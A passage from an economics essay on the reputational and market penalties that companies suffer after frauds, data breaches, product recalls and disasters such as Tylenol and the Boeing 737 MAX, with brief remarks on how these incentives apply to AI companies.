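Financial penalties may also make weaker airlines less safe. In data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that higher profits were followed by fewer accidents the next year. An increase of five percentage points in an airline's operating margin, say from 5% to 10%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal ones. The link seemed strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. If low profits cause accidents, a penalty could leave a struggling airline with less money for safety, even though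 fear of that penalty encouraged care beforehand.

### When the victim is an outsider

The largest reputational penalties in this literature follow fraud. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, studied how share prices moved when the press reported fraud allegations against companies. Fines and legal costs explained only a small part of the fall in share prices, and Karpoff and Lott attributed most of the rest to lost reputation.

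Karpoff's later study of misreported accounts, with Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, found even larger losses, averaging about 38% of a company's value. About two-thirds of that was reputational, more than seven times all the legal penalties combined.

Pollution, by contrast, brought little or no reputational penalty on average. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied listed companies that had broken environmental laws. Share prices fell when the news came out, but only by about as much as the fines, damages and clean-up costs. Companies with larger legal penalties also lost more market value.

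Armour, Mayer and Polo found the same contrast among 40 British enforcement cases. Companies suffered reputational losses when they had wronged their customers or investors, but not when they had harmed third parties. A bank that sells unsuitable investments harms customers whose future business it needs, whereas weak checks on money laundering mainly harm the victims of crimes committed elsewhere.

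The likely reason is that injured outsiders weren't buying from the company, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Suppose a chemical company is worth $1 billion, and each of two failures does $50 million of harm. In the first, a contaminated product injures customers, and a tenth of all customers leave for good. The company loses roughly $100 million of future profit, even if nobody sues. In the second, the factory poisons a river. Customers still get the same product at the same price, so few have a selfish reason to leave, and the company loses only what courts and regulators make it pay.

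Customers sometimes act on behalf of strangers, for example by joining a boycott, and investors or employees may leave a company out of disgust. The pollution results suggest that these reactions are usually too weak to affect a company's value much. They may matter more when the harm is unusually visible. The pollution results can't rule that out, because they average over many violations, most of them obscure.

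The contrast between customers and outsiders is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of studies might suggest. Armour and colleagues compared cases from the same authorities, which rules out many other explanations, but they had only 40 cases to split between two groups. Fraud and pollution also differ in more than who was hurt. Faked accounts give people reason to doubt every other figure the company publishes, which a chemical spill does not. And when investors are the victims of a fraud, they also set the share price, so it may reflect their anger better than that of other victims.

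Harm to customers doesn't guarantee a large penalty either. Defective cars and crashed aircraft injure customers, yet the estimated losses are around 1% or less in several of these studies.

Customers can also learn about their own safety from some harms to outsiders. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian because its software misjudged the road, the same software could injure the next passenger, so the company could lose passengers after hurting someone who had never used its service. An oil spill, by contrast, gives a motorist no reason to think the company's petrol is bad. An image generator that lets users make fake sexual pictures of a classmate is closer to the oil spill. The tool works as its users wanted, and the person it harms may never have been a customer.

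### Stolen data and the $277 billion estimate

Data breaches should carry a reputational penalty, since many of the victims are customers. In a 2025 paper, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies from 2012 to 2022. They put the total loss at $277 billion, or about $25 billion a year.

That total mostly reflects the size of a few companies. The mean loss was about $1.7 billion per incident, but the median was $123 million. A 1% fall at a company worth $1 trillion adds $10 billion to the total, whether or not the incident caused the fall. The average percentage loss is more useful, and it was between 0.74% and 0.89% depending on the method.

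To test whether an average of that size could be due to chance, researchers divide it by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. By convention, they treat the result as statistically significant if this test statistic is above about 2 or below about -2. In one version of the test, covering 126 incidents at 48 companies, the statistic was 2.58 before any correction. If there were no real effect, a result at least that strong would occur about one time in a hundred.

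One correction allows for the tendency of similar companies' shares to move together. The average correlation between the companies' unexplained returns was only 0.012, but it adds up over many companies. The correction multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (n − 1)r

where n is the number of companies and r the average correlation. With 48 companies this comes to about 1.56, so they provide only as much information as 31 independent ones would. The test statistic drops to about 2.1.

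The other correction allows for the wider price swings that follow bad news. If a share price usually swings by 1% a day but swings by 2% after a cyberattack, the test statistic for a given average fall should be half what the calm period would suggest. With both corrections, the statistic is 1.23, too low to rule out chance. It was even closer to zero in the other versions of the test.

Maréchal and colleagues write that the uncorrected results were significant well below the 1% level, but their test statistics of 1.86 to 2.58 correspond to p-values of about 6% to 1%. The evidence for a general loss was therefore only moderate even before the corrections. The corrections also don't show that cyber incidents cost companies nothing, because with a statistic of 1.23, the true average could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 2% to a small gain.

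The 2025 paper revises the study that Celeny and colleagues released in February 2024 and has the same main results, so it shouldn't count as an independent finding. The revision adds discussion of how attacks affect other companies, which helps explain why the corrections matter.

When Maréchal and colleagues split the incidents into eleven types, only data breaches stood out, with an average loss of about 1.2% to 1.3%. This fits the pattern of losses following harm to customers. They also cite a 2003 study by Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, which found significant losses after breaches of confidential data but not after other security failures. But the new evidence is fragile, because one of the two estimates for data breaches is significant only at the 10% level, and about one of eleven types would reach that level by chance.

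The result for health companies is weaker than the 5.2% figure suggests. It appears to rest on about ten incidents and is not statistically significant even at the 10% level. Patients may well care more about leaked medical records than shoppers care about leaked addresses, and health companies face stricter privacy laws. With so few incidents, we can't tell which of these explains the result, or whether it is due to chance.

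A short window may also miss losses that build up slowly. Maréchal and colleagues cite Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), who found that companies with data breaches underperformed by 3.5% over the following year. This larger estimate is less certain, because a year of returns also reflects much more unrelated news.

Companies also have little reason to fear the direct costs. Sasha Romanosky (2016), whose work is described in the same paper, examined more than 12,000 cyber incidents. The average cost to the company was $6 million, but the median was only $170,000, about as much as a typical company in his data spent on computer security in a year. He suggested that modest spending on security might therefore be sensible for the companies. That calculation leaves out the harm to the people whose data was stolen, who may never learn which company lost it.

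## How soon do customers return, and do rivals gain or lose?

A share price can fall within hours of bad news, but the drop only reflects what investors expect the company to lose. Sales records show whether customers left and how long they stayed away. Several of the best-documented brands regained most of their business within about a year of a product-harm crisis, a publicised case in which a product turns out to be defective or dangerous.

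### The Tylenol poisonings

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's leading painkiller, held 35% of its market and brought in 15% to 20% of the company's profits, according to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982). The company recalled 31 million bottles, although the FBI and, at first, the US drug regulator advised against it. The recall cost about $100 million before tax.

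After the poisonings, Tylenol's market share fell to 7%, according to Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983), or 5%, according to Polinsky and Shavell. Within ten weeks, Johnson & Johnson began putting the capsules back on shelves in triple-sealed packages, and it gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each. A year after the poisonings, Tylenol's share was nearly 29%, more than four-fifths of its earlier level.

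Few people, including customers, had expected this. In early surveys that Moore describes, 87% of Tylenol users understood that the maker was not responsible for the deaths, yet 61% said they were unlikely to buy the extra-strength capsules again. Half said the same about the tablets. So customers may avoid a company they don't blame, and what they say in the first weeks does not reliably predict what they will buy a year later.

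Shareholders lost far more than the cost of the recall. The share price fell 15% within a few days, from about $46 to $39. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992) put the company's loss at 29%, or $2.31 billion, in a study that also covered the packaging rules that followed. Their figures imply that the company had been worth about $8 billion, so the initial 15% fall was a loss of roughly $1.2 billion, twelve times the cost of the recall.

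Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson's losses far exceeded both its direct costs and the losses it shared with other painkiller makers. He took this as support for Klein and Leffler's theory that a brand name is an asset a company can forfeit. Of the later painkiller poisonings he examined, only a second Tylenol case, in 1986, brought significant stock-market losses, and the other brands had much less reputation to lose. Fear of a disaster should therefore be strongest at companies that customers already trust.

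Winning customers back was expensive. *Brand Names* (Maloney, 1999), lecture notes by Mitchell's co-author, estimates that a year of advertising after the poisonings cost about as much as the stock-market loss. Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* gives a much lower figure of $300 million for the recall and relaunch together, which is still three times the cost of the recall alone. A chart of Tylenol's market share doesn't show any of these costs.

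Johnson & Johnson was not at fault in 1982, so its 2010 recall of Tylenol products over problems in its own manufacturing is a better test of how customers treat a careless company. Pink Sheet (2010), a trade publication, reported a survey in which consumers rated Tylenol about as highly as its rival Advil on several measures of loyalty and intention to buy. But the 1982 surveys are a reason not to put much weight on stated intentions.

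*Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, presents the recovery as proof that markets make products safer. Customers did reward the new packaging, but most of them went back to buying Tylenol while it still came in capsules that could be poisoned. Johnson & Johnson gave up the capsules only in 1986, after another woman had died, and her mother called the decision "three years too late".

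### Contaminated peanut butter

In June 1996, Australian health officials linked more than 100 cases of salmonella poisoning to peanut butter from Kraft. The company withdrew both its brands, Eta and Kraft, for 21 weeks. Contaminated nuts from an outside supplier had gone into Eta. The company withdrew its main brand, Kraft, only as a precaution.

*The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness* (Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe, 2007) tracked the brands' weekly sales at a large supermarket chain until the end of 1999. In the first four weeks after the brands returned, Eta's sales were 59% below their pre-crisis level and Kraft's were 29% below. The study also compared each brand's revenue with an estimate of what it would have earned without the crisis.

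| Period | Eta | Kraft |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1996 | −90% | −84% |
| First half of 1997 | −7% | −6% |
| Second half of 1997 | +2% | −2% |

The two brands lost about AU$1.86 million at this chain, about 91% of it in the second half of 1996, when they were off the shelves most of the time. Customers who refused to buy the brands after they returned account for only a small part of the loss. Being forced off the market can cost a company far more than distrust does, which matters for any business that needs a permit to operate.

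The crisis also did damage that revenue figures don't show. Before the crisis, Eta's long-run advertising elasticity was 0.32, meaning that 10% more advertising would eventually raise sales by about 3.2%. Afterwards it was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Kraft's fell from 0.34 to 0.24. To recover Eta's early loss of sales through advertising alone, the company would have had to spend about AU$374,000 a week permanently, compared with AU$70,000 if advertising had still worked as well as before. It had been spending about AU$3,400 a week. In the first month, it spent nothing on advertising Eta and put its money into Kraft, the stronger brand.

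Kraft may also have lost some of its ability to charge more than its rivals. After the crisis, a 10% price rise would have cut its short-run sales by about 30%, compared with 5% before the crisis, though the earlier estimate was very imprecise. In Klein and Leffler's model, the premium that customers pay gives a company a reason to keep its quality high, so a brand can regain its sales and still have less reason to protect its name if its premium has shrunk.

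Purchase records cover 615 households in Melbourne and Sydney that had bought some brand of peanut butter before the crisis. By the end of 2000, 49% had bought Kraft since its return, after a median wait of 196 days. Only 20% had bought Eta, after a median wait of 341 days. Households returned sooner if they had been loyal to the brand, had bought it recently or ate a lot of peanut butter. The protective effect of loyalty faded with time, and more than 15% of it was lost during the recall itself.

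In Moore's Tylenol surveys, too, frequent users were much more willing to return than occasional ones. A company whose sales depend on heavy users can therefore recover even if many light users never come back. Heavy users may know the product best, but they also find it hardest to change their habits.

### Blame and publicity in sixty recalls

The Australian peanut butter crisis is a single case, and it affected the whole market, which leaves no unaffected part for comparison. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe (2012) studied sixty grocery recalls in Britain and the Netherlands between 2000 and 2007. They compared households' purchases in the year before and the year after each recall. Press coverage of the recalls varied widely. All 17 British newspapers they searched reported salmonella in Cadbury chocolate, while only one reported bursting bottles of Bacardi Breezer.

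In the grocery recalls that Cleeren and colleagues studied, more publicity did not measurably reduce the share of purchases that a brand kept. This is a problem for the argument from vivid incidents, which relies on publicity to drive customers away. Cleeren and colleagues suggest that news coverage hurts a brand's image but also keeps people aware of the brand. They found weak evidence that advertising worked better after a well-publicised recall. Investors seemed to react differently in Jarrell and Peltzman's study of drug recalls, where newspaper coverage was associated with larger losses. The grocery recalls were all voluntary, however, and Cleeren and colleagues caution that a crisis with several deaths might have different effects.

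When brands accepted the blame for a recall, their advertising lost about 85% of its usual effect and their customers became more sensitive to price, though the brands did not clearly lose more market share as a direct result. Companies admitted fault in only a fifth of the cases, so these findings rest on about a dozen recalls. Sales across the product category held up better when one brand took the blame, presumably because shoppers stopped suspecting the others. A company that has caused harm therefore has a commercial reason to stay vague about whose fault it was, even though admitting fault would help its rivals and inform its customers.

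Loyal customers cut back more than others in these sixty recalls, which seems to contradict the peanut-butter evidence. Cleeren and colleagues think loyal customers feel betrayed. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because a household that bought only one brand can't increase that brand's share of its purchases, while a household that rarely bought it can't reduce the share much. The two findings also concern different behavior, since a loyal customer may be among the first to try the brand again and still buy less of it than before.

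### A phone that caught fire

Customers can return just as fast to an expensive product. Samsung launched the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016 and recalled 2.5 million of the phones two weeks later because some batteries had caught fire. Some of the replacements caught fire too. In October, Samsung discontinued the model and US authorities banned it from flights.

Samsung's mobile division earned only about 0.1 trillion won in the third quarter of 2016, down from 2.4 trillion a year earlier. In the next quarter it earned 2.5 trillion, slightly more than in the same quarter of 2015. Buyers had moved to other Samsung phones, which did not have the fault. In January 2017 the company blamed defects in batteries from two suppliers and announced stricter battery tests.

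A failure can carry a large penalty even if the brand recovers quickly, because the immediate costs can be high. Samsung's brand recovered within months, but the episode still cost the company more than $5 billion by its own estimates, mostly in returned phones and lost sales of the abandoned model. That loss was a powerful reason to test batteries.

### What a temporary loss is worth

Suppose a disaster cuts a company's profit by $50 million in the first year, and a fraction f of the remaining loss then disappears each year as customers return. If the company discounts the future at a rate r, the whole loss is worth this much today:

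$50 million / (r + f)

At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent loss of profit comes to $500 million. The loss is $83 million if half of the profit still missing returns each year, and $45 million if all of it returns after one year.

A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by six percentage points would then save the company $30 million, $5 million or $2.7 million a year. If the safeguard cost $10 million a year, the company would buy it only if it expected the loss to be permanent. But if recalling the product and advertising it again cost another $100 million, the safeguard would save $11 million a year even if half of the loss disappeared each year, and the company would buy it. An AI company that can correct a chatbot with a software update has no stock to destroy or shelves to refill, so its incentive to buy safeguards depends more on the fear of losing customers.

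Forgiveness can also be useful, because a company would gain nothing by fixing a problem if its customers would never come back. The incentive is best when customers return only after the company has fixed the problem, but that requires them to know whether it has.

### When rivals gain and when they lose

A company also has more to lose from a failure if its customers can move to a rival. Economists call the failure's effect on competitors a spillover, and it can help or hurt them.

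During the peanut-butter recall, a rival brand, Sanitarium, spent 36 times as much on advertising as before and told customers that it roasted its own nuts. Its sales tripled, but the increase equaled only 28% of what the recalled brands, Eta and Kraft, had been selling at the chain. The rest of their customers bought other brands or went without. Sanitarium's sales fell by half once Eta and Kraft returned.

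In 2007, the US safety regulator issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, 80% more than in 2006, according to NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*. Many of the products had too much lead in their paint, and almost all the recalled toys came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found that companies with recalls sold fewer toys of the types involved, relative to their other toys. They found no sign that distrust spread to the same companies' dissimilar toys, but toy makers with no recalls also suffered large losses.

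Parents seem to have concluded that a kind of toy was dangerous, more than that a particular company was careless. That may have been sensible, since many companies used similar factories. But because parents didn't know which companies tested well, a company that had paid for better testing benefited less from it.

Rivals can gain customers and still lose market value. After the Tylenol poisonings, the maker of Anacin-3, a competing painkiller, ran its factories around the clock. Yet Dowdell and colleagues found that 28 other drug companies lost an average of $310 million each in market value. Their shares fell around the proceedings on new packaging rules, not around the poisonings. The total loss, about $8.7 billion, was almost four times Johnson & Johnson's own. Safety seals alone seem unlikely to cost that much, so investors may have expected further regulation, or other news may have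 moved the shares. If the threat of regulation caused even part of the loss, then such threats can lower share prices across an industry that customers still trust.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal hurt other German carmakers. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat in pollution tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, a 2019 working paper by Rüdiger Bachmann and co-authors, estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together sold about 105,000 fewer cars in the United States as a result, worth $5.2 billion. Those brands gained some of Volkswagen's former customers, but lost more sales because buyers trusted German carmakers less and some turned away from diesel. The distrust was partly justified, since the parent company of Mercedes-Benz agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US government claims that it had cheated on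 emissions too.

People may generalise even more readily about AI. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on mistakes in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants were more likely to expect a second algorithm to fail after learning that one had failed than to expect a second person to make a mistake after learning that one had. This seems to be because people see AI systems as more alike than humans are.

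In Srinivasan and Abi's experiments, people often blamed a company less for an algorithm's mistake. Together with the experiments above, this suggests that some of the penalty for an AI failure may move from the company that caused it to AI companies in general. If passengers think all robotaxis are alike, a safer service can't easily attract the customers of a dangerous one. Neither set of experiments followed real purchases, though, and people who use several chatbots every day may learn to tell them apart.

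### Shared reputations

Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) explains how this kind of reputation works. Outsiders see only part of each member's record, so they also judge members by what the group has done. A newcomer to a distrusted group starts out distrusted and has less to gain from behaving well, because few people will notice or believe it. If the newcomer behaves badly, that confirms the group's reputation. One period of bad behaviour can therefore damage a group long after the original offenders have left.

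Sharing a loss weakens each company's motive to be careful. Suppose there are five equal AI companies, and an incident at any one of them costs the industry $1 billion, spread evenly. Each company can buy the $40 million safeguard from the earlier examples, which would save the industry $60 million a year. Only $12 million of that would go to the company that pays for the safeguard, so no company would buy it alone.

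But the companies also have a reason to make a deal. If all five buy the safeguard, each pays $40 million and saves $60 million, because it is also protected from the others' mistakes. Each would still prefer to let the other four pay, so the deal needs inspections and a way to punish cheating. The deal will also cover only harm that costs the industry money.

(The first effect depends on the loss being shared out. If the company at fault suffers its full loss and its rivals suffer extra losses on top, its own motive is as strong as before, and the reason to make a deal is stronger.)

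American nuclear operators made such a deal after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They feared that another accident at any plant could close every plant, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. Joseph Rees described how it worked in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Teams that included staff from other companies inspected and graded each plant, and the institute disclosed the grades at an annual meeting of chief executives. A poor grade embarrassed an executive in front of his peers and could also raise the plant's insurance premium.

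Embarrassment was not always enough. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticised the company's leadership so severely that it helped force out senior executives. Rees concluded that self-policing worked partly because the companies knew the regulator could step in.

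The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but its programme, Responsible Care, at first had no outside inspections or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that American companies in the programme reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. Most nuclear operators also had local monopolies in the 1980s, so they could help each other without losing customers, whereas AI companies would have to share safety methods with their rivals.

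## Do companies become safer after a disaster, and does it last?

A company can respond to a disaster without becoming much safer, as Responsible Care showed. A penalty therefore protects people only if it changes what the company does. Several studies have measured such changes, mostly among carmakers and drugmakers.

### What carmakers did after recalls

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 car makes sold in the United States from 1995 to 2011. They measured the size of each make's recalls in one year, how many faults owners of its new cars reported the next year, and how many injuries and further recalls came the year after that. They left out injuries from accidents that were the driver's fault.

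Car safety improved modestly after larger recalls. When the number of cars a make recalled rose by about four times its yearly sales (a recall can cover many years' models), injuries later fell by four to seven per million cars sold, compared with an average of about 70. The number of recalls fell by 0.3 or 0.4 a year, compared with an average of seven. Owners also reported fewer faults in all the make's new models, including those it had not recalled, which suggests that carmakers learned more than how to repair the original defect.

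By these estimates, better new cars account for between a fifth and a half of the fall in injuries. Some of the rest may come from repairs to cars already on the road, which a recall prompts even if the company learns nothing. The study also followed each recall for only two years.

Highly rated car brands showed no measurable gain in reliability after large recalls, while poorly rated ones clearly improved. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that a good reputation protects a company from blame, which leaves it less motivated to change. Mitchell's work on Tylenol implied that trusted companies have the most to fear from a disaster. Both could be true if trusted companies are careful before a disaster and complacent after surviving one.

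Publicity may have a similarly uneven effect. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm’s Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) found that news coverage influenced companies' decisions to recall products voluntarily only when the defect was severe. The amount of coverage mattered less for manufacturers whose products the media rated well.

It also seems to matter whether a company acts by choice. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied all US recalls by makers of passenger cars from 1966 to 1999. Voluntary recalls did more than mandated ones to reduce the number of mandated recalls a company faced later. Haunschild and Rhee think this is partly because companies learn less deeply when they are ordered to act. But a company that gets used to recalling cars early also leaves the regulator fewer recalls to order, even if its cars are no better.

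### Learning, then forgetting

The magazine strategy+business described a study of more than 4,600 space launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had already had a failed launch were less likely to fail in later launches than those that had not.

Such results are easy to misread. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* sets out the usual method, which in simplified form is

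chance of failure = α + β × past successes + γ × past failures + other factors

The negative γ that researchers treat as a sign of learning can appear without any learning if they compare each organisation only with its own average. Suppose a rocket company fails twice in ten launches, purely by chance. Every launch after the second failure succeeds, so the company seems to have learned from its failures. Park, Lehman and Ramanujam (2023), in *Driven to Distraction*, call the research on whether organisations learn from failure "inconclusive and even conflicting".

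One reason for the conflict may be that organisations learn and then forget. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) tested this on companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). An error counted as serious if the company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, failed to win approval for a new one, or had to add a prominent warning to a label.

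After a serious error, companies tested drugs more, published more articles on new clinical trials and applied for significantly fewer patents. The shift towards safety weakened over time, and the activities that replaced it led to new errors. However, these measures track where companies put their effort, not how safe their drugs were. Some of the extra testing may also have been unavoidable, because companies often need new trials to win approval for a drug the regulator has rejected.

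In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn*, Polidoro explained why some organisations forget the lessons of a disaster. The media and the public lose interest, and early success in avoiding a repeat makes people in the organisation feel safe. New products and cost cuts then seem more urgent than safety. Staff who remember the disaster also leave. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia seventeen years later, and official investigators blamed management failures both times.

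Liu and Triantis simulated this cycle in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. In their model, a serious error raises an organisation's attention to safety, which then fades. If the increase lost a fifth of what remained each year, about a third of it would be left after five years and about a tenth after ten. The simulation uses no new data, but it highlights the difficulty that careful organisations have fewer errors to learn from. Forgetting should therefore be a bigger problem for disasters that happen decades apart.

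Even a thorough response can fail within a few years. Psych Safety, a website about safety at work, describes a US hospital that tightened its procedures in 2001 after an overdose of the blood thinner heparin at an affiliated hospital. It stored different strengths of the drug separately and trained staff to check them. Five years later, five nurses independently gave six infants the same thousandfold overdose over one weekend, and three of the infants died.

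### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's experience casts doubt on the view that a large enough penalty makes a company safe. Two of its 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor kept pushing the plane's nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and the US ban lasted 20 months.

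By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding of the 737 MAX to cost it more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, much of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the US regulator. US transport officials then valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million, which puts the loss of life at about $3.5 billion. Boeing's losses probably exceeded the harm it caused, even counting the airlines' losses. A company that expected to lose that much from another disaster would have an adequate incentive to prevent one.

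On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills a space where some airlines have an extra exit. Nobody died, and eight people had minor injuries.

Four bolts that should have held the panel were missing when the plane left the factory, according to *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. Boeing workers had opened the panel in September 2023 to repair rivets but had not filed the required record. Someone closed it the next day, when no worker qualified to do so was on shift. Because there was no record, no inspector checked the panel, and insulation soon covered the place where the bolts should have been.

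Boeing had known for years that workers had trouble with its instruction for removing parts. It substantially revised the instruction 11 times from 2013 to 2023. Between 2018 and 2023 there were 16 cases of non-compliance involving the instruction, nine of which Boeing reported itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, accepted every correction Boeing proposed. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at the factory but did not mention the instruction in any of them.

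The NTSB could not determine whether Boeing's safety culture had contributed to the accident. It planned to survey staff in October 2024, but a strike stopped production for seven weeks and the NTSB dropped the survey. In interviews, some factory workers felt free to raise concerns, while others feared reprisals. None could describe the safety management system that Boeing had started using in 2021. In February 2024, an expert panel created under a 2020 law had found "a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other members of the organization" on safety culture.

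NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the weaknesses that led to Boeing's door plug blowout could have caused other accidents (NTSB, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). She credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements but said the company needed to do more (OPB, 2025).

The FAA has since loosened its restrictions on Boeing. It had taken away Boeing's authority to certify new 737 MAX planes as airworthy in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA fully restored this authority in July 2026. For the eight months before that, the FAA had compared the results of Boeing's inspectors with those of its own and found them similar.

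In October 2026, the FAA approved the largest version of the plane, the MAX 10. Boeing expects to deliver the first one in 2027, four years later than it once planned. It is also opening another 737 production line, which must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). These approvals are evidence that Boeing's factories have improved, but accidents are too rare to show yet whether its planes are safer.

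### Why the penalty did not prevent the next failure

Boeing's customers had few alternatives, because Airbus is its only large rival for planes of this size and any airline that switched would have to join the queue there. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) reported 1,555 undelivered orders for the MAX 10, over 30% of all outstanding 737 MAX orders. That puts the total at around 5,000 planes, or eight to nine years of production at 47 a month, the rate Boeing has been trying to sustain according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Alaska Airlines ordered 105 MAX 10s in January 2026, two years after the panel blew out of one of its planes.

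A lack of rivals helps explain why Boeing kept its customers, but not why such a large loss failed to prevent another serious failure. The loss itself may have contributed to that failure. After the grounding, Boeing cut production and its workforce shrank, and the pandemic made this worse. In 2022, it tried to return to its earlier output and hired people who had never worked in manufacturing. The NTSB found that Boeing had not assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce. Similarly, in Rose's study of airlines, lower profits preceded more accidents.

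The evidence that managers pushed workers too hard is weaker. Several workers told the NTSB they felt pressure to meet deadlines, but most considered it a normal part of the job, and none said anyone had pressed them to do work beyond their abilities. But the NTSB interviewed only a few of the factory's workers.

After the crashes, Boeing rewrote the flight software and regulators required new pilot training. These were the best-known changes, but they didn't address the poor factory training and confusing factory instructions that caused the door plug to come loose. The trouble with those instructions had begun at least five years before the first crash.

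Boeing had tried repeatedly to solve that problem, which suggests it lacked the ability more than the motive. A penalty can persuade a company to spend more on safety, but the company still has to find out what is going wrong. A larger fine after the crashes might have done little to prevent the door plug failure.

One later failure doesn't prove that Boeing learned nothing, since the company may have prevented other accidents without anyone knowing. The 2024 failure killed no one, but that was partly luck, because the missing bolts could easily have caused deaths.

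### Fixing what the public saw

A company can respond to how vivid a failure was instead of how dangerous its cause is. Suppose it has ten similar weaknesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, and one of them has just caused one. Fixing that weakness costs $5 million a year and prevents $10 million a year in expected harm. Retraining the whole workforce would cost $40 million a year and prevent another $50 million a year in expected harm.

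Society benefits from both measures. But if customers return as soon as the company announces the first, retraining won't win back any more of them. The company will then pay for retraining only if it still fears another disaster, and that fear may fade.

After the door-plug accident, Boeing and its supplier designed extra devices to hold the panel in place even without its bolts. The new design also stops workers from fitting the cabin wall over an unsecured panel, and leaves any removed bolts hanging in view on cords. It's a sensible fix for one panel, but it doesn't stop workers from removing other parts without a record. So the NTSB also told Boeing to train its workers more systematically and to look for the root causes of repeated violations. Boeing made some broader changes, such as tracking its workers' skill levels and the hours they spent redoing work.

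Companies can also manage the publicity. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* described research on 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013, of which 73% came in clusters. The researchers suspected that carmakers wait for a rival's recall so that their own attracts less attention. Some clusters could have another cause, such as a faulty part from a shared supplier. If carmakers do wait, fear of publicity leaves drivers in defective cars for longer.

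A company may also reduce its legal risk without reducing the danger. After a publicised case of bad medical advice, a chatbot company could add a warning telling users to consult a doctor. The warning might help the company in court even if most users ignored it and the chatbot's advice stayed the same.

### What companies do after AI incidents

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on AI in *When AI Fails, What Works*. They collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three public databases and used a language model to identify the measures each article reported. The model found measures in 6,893 articles (71%) and sorted them into 32 types, with up to five types per article.

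About 40% of the resulting labels fell outside a list of safety measures that MIT had compiled from published frameworks. These included shutting down a feature, investigating the cause, training staff, paying compensation and facing a lawsuit. Another was "Avoidance & Denial", in which a company rejects responsibility or says that no harm occurred. Popchanovska and colleagues count this as mitigation even though they describe it as a way to limit liability, not to reduce the harm, so the number of measures is a poor guide to how much safer anyone became.

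The study recorded the measures that journalists reported, often soon after the incident, and some of these were only promises. Despite its title, it did not test which measures work. In one article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the measures included an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and a statement that thousands of people would flag content. The article can't show whether those people were still at work a year later, or whether children saw fewer such videos.

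The data also over-represent vivid incidents, because Popchanovska and colleagues counted articles. An incident that many newspapers covered can appear many times, and harm that no journalist noticed doesn't appear at all. The 29% of articles with no reported measures are hard to interpret, because a company may have fixed the problem quietly or after the article came out.

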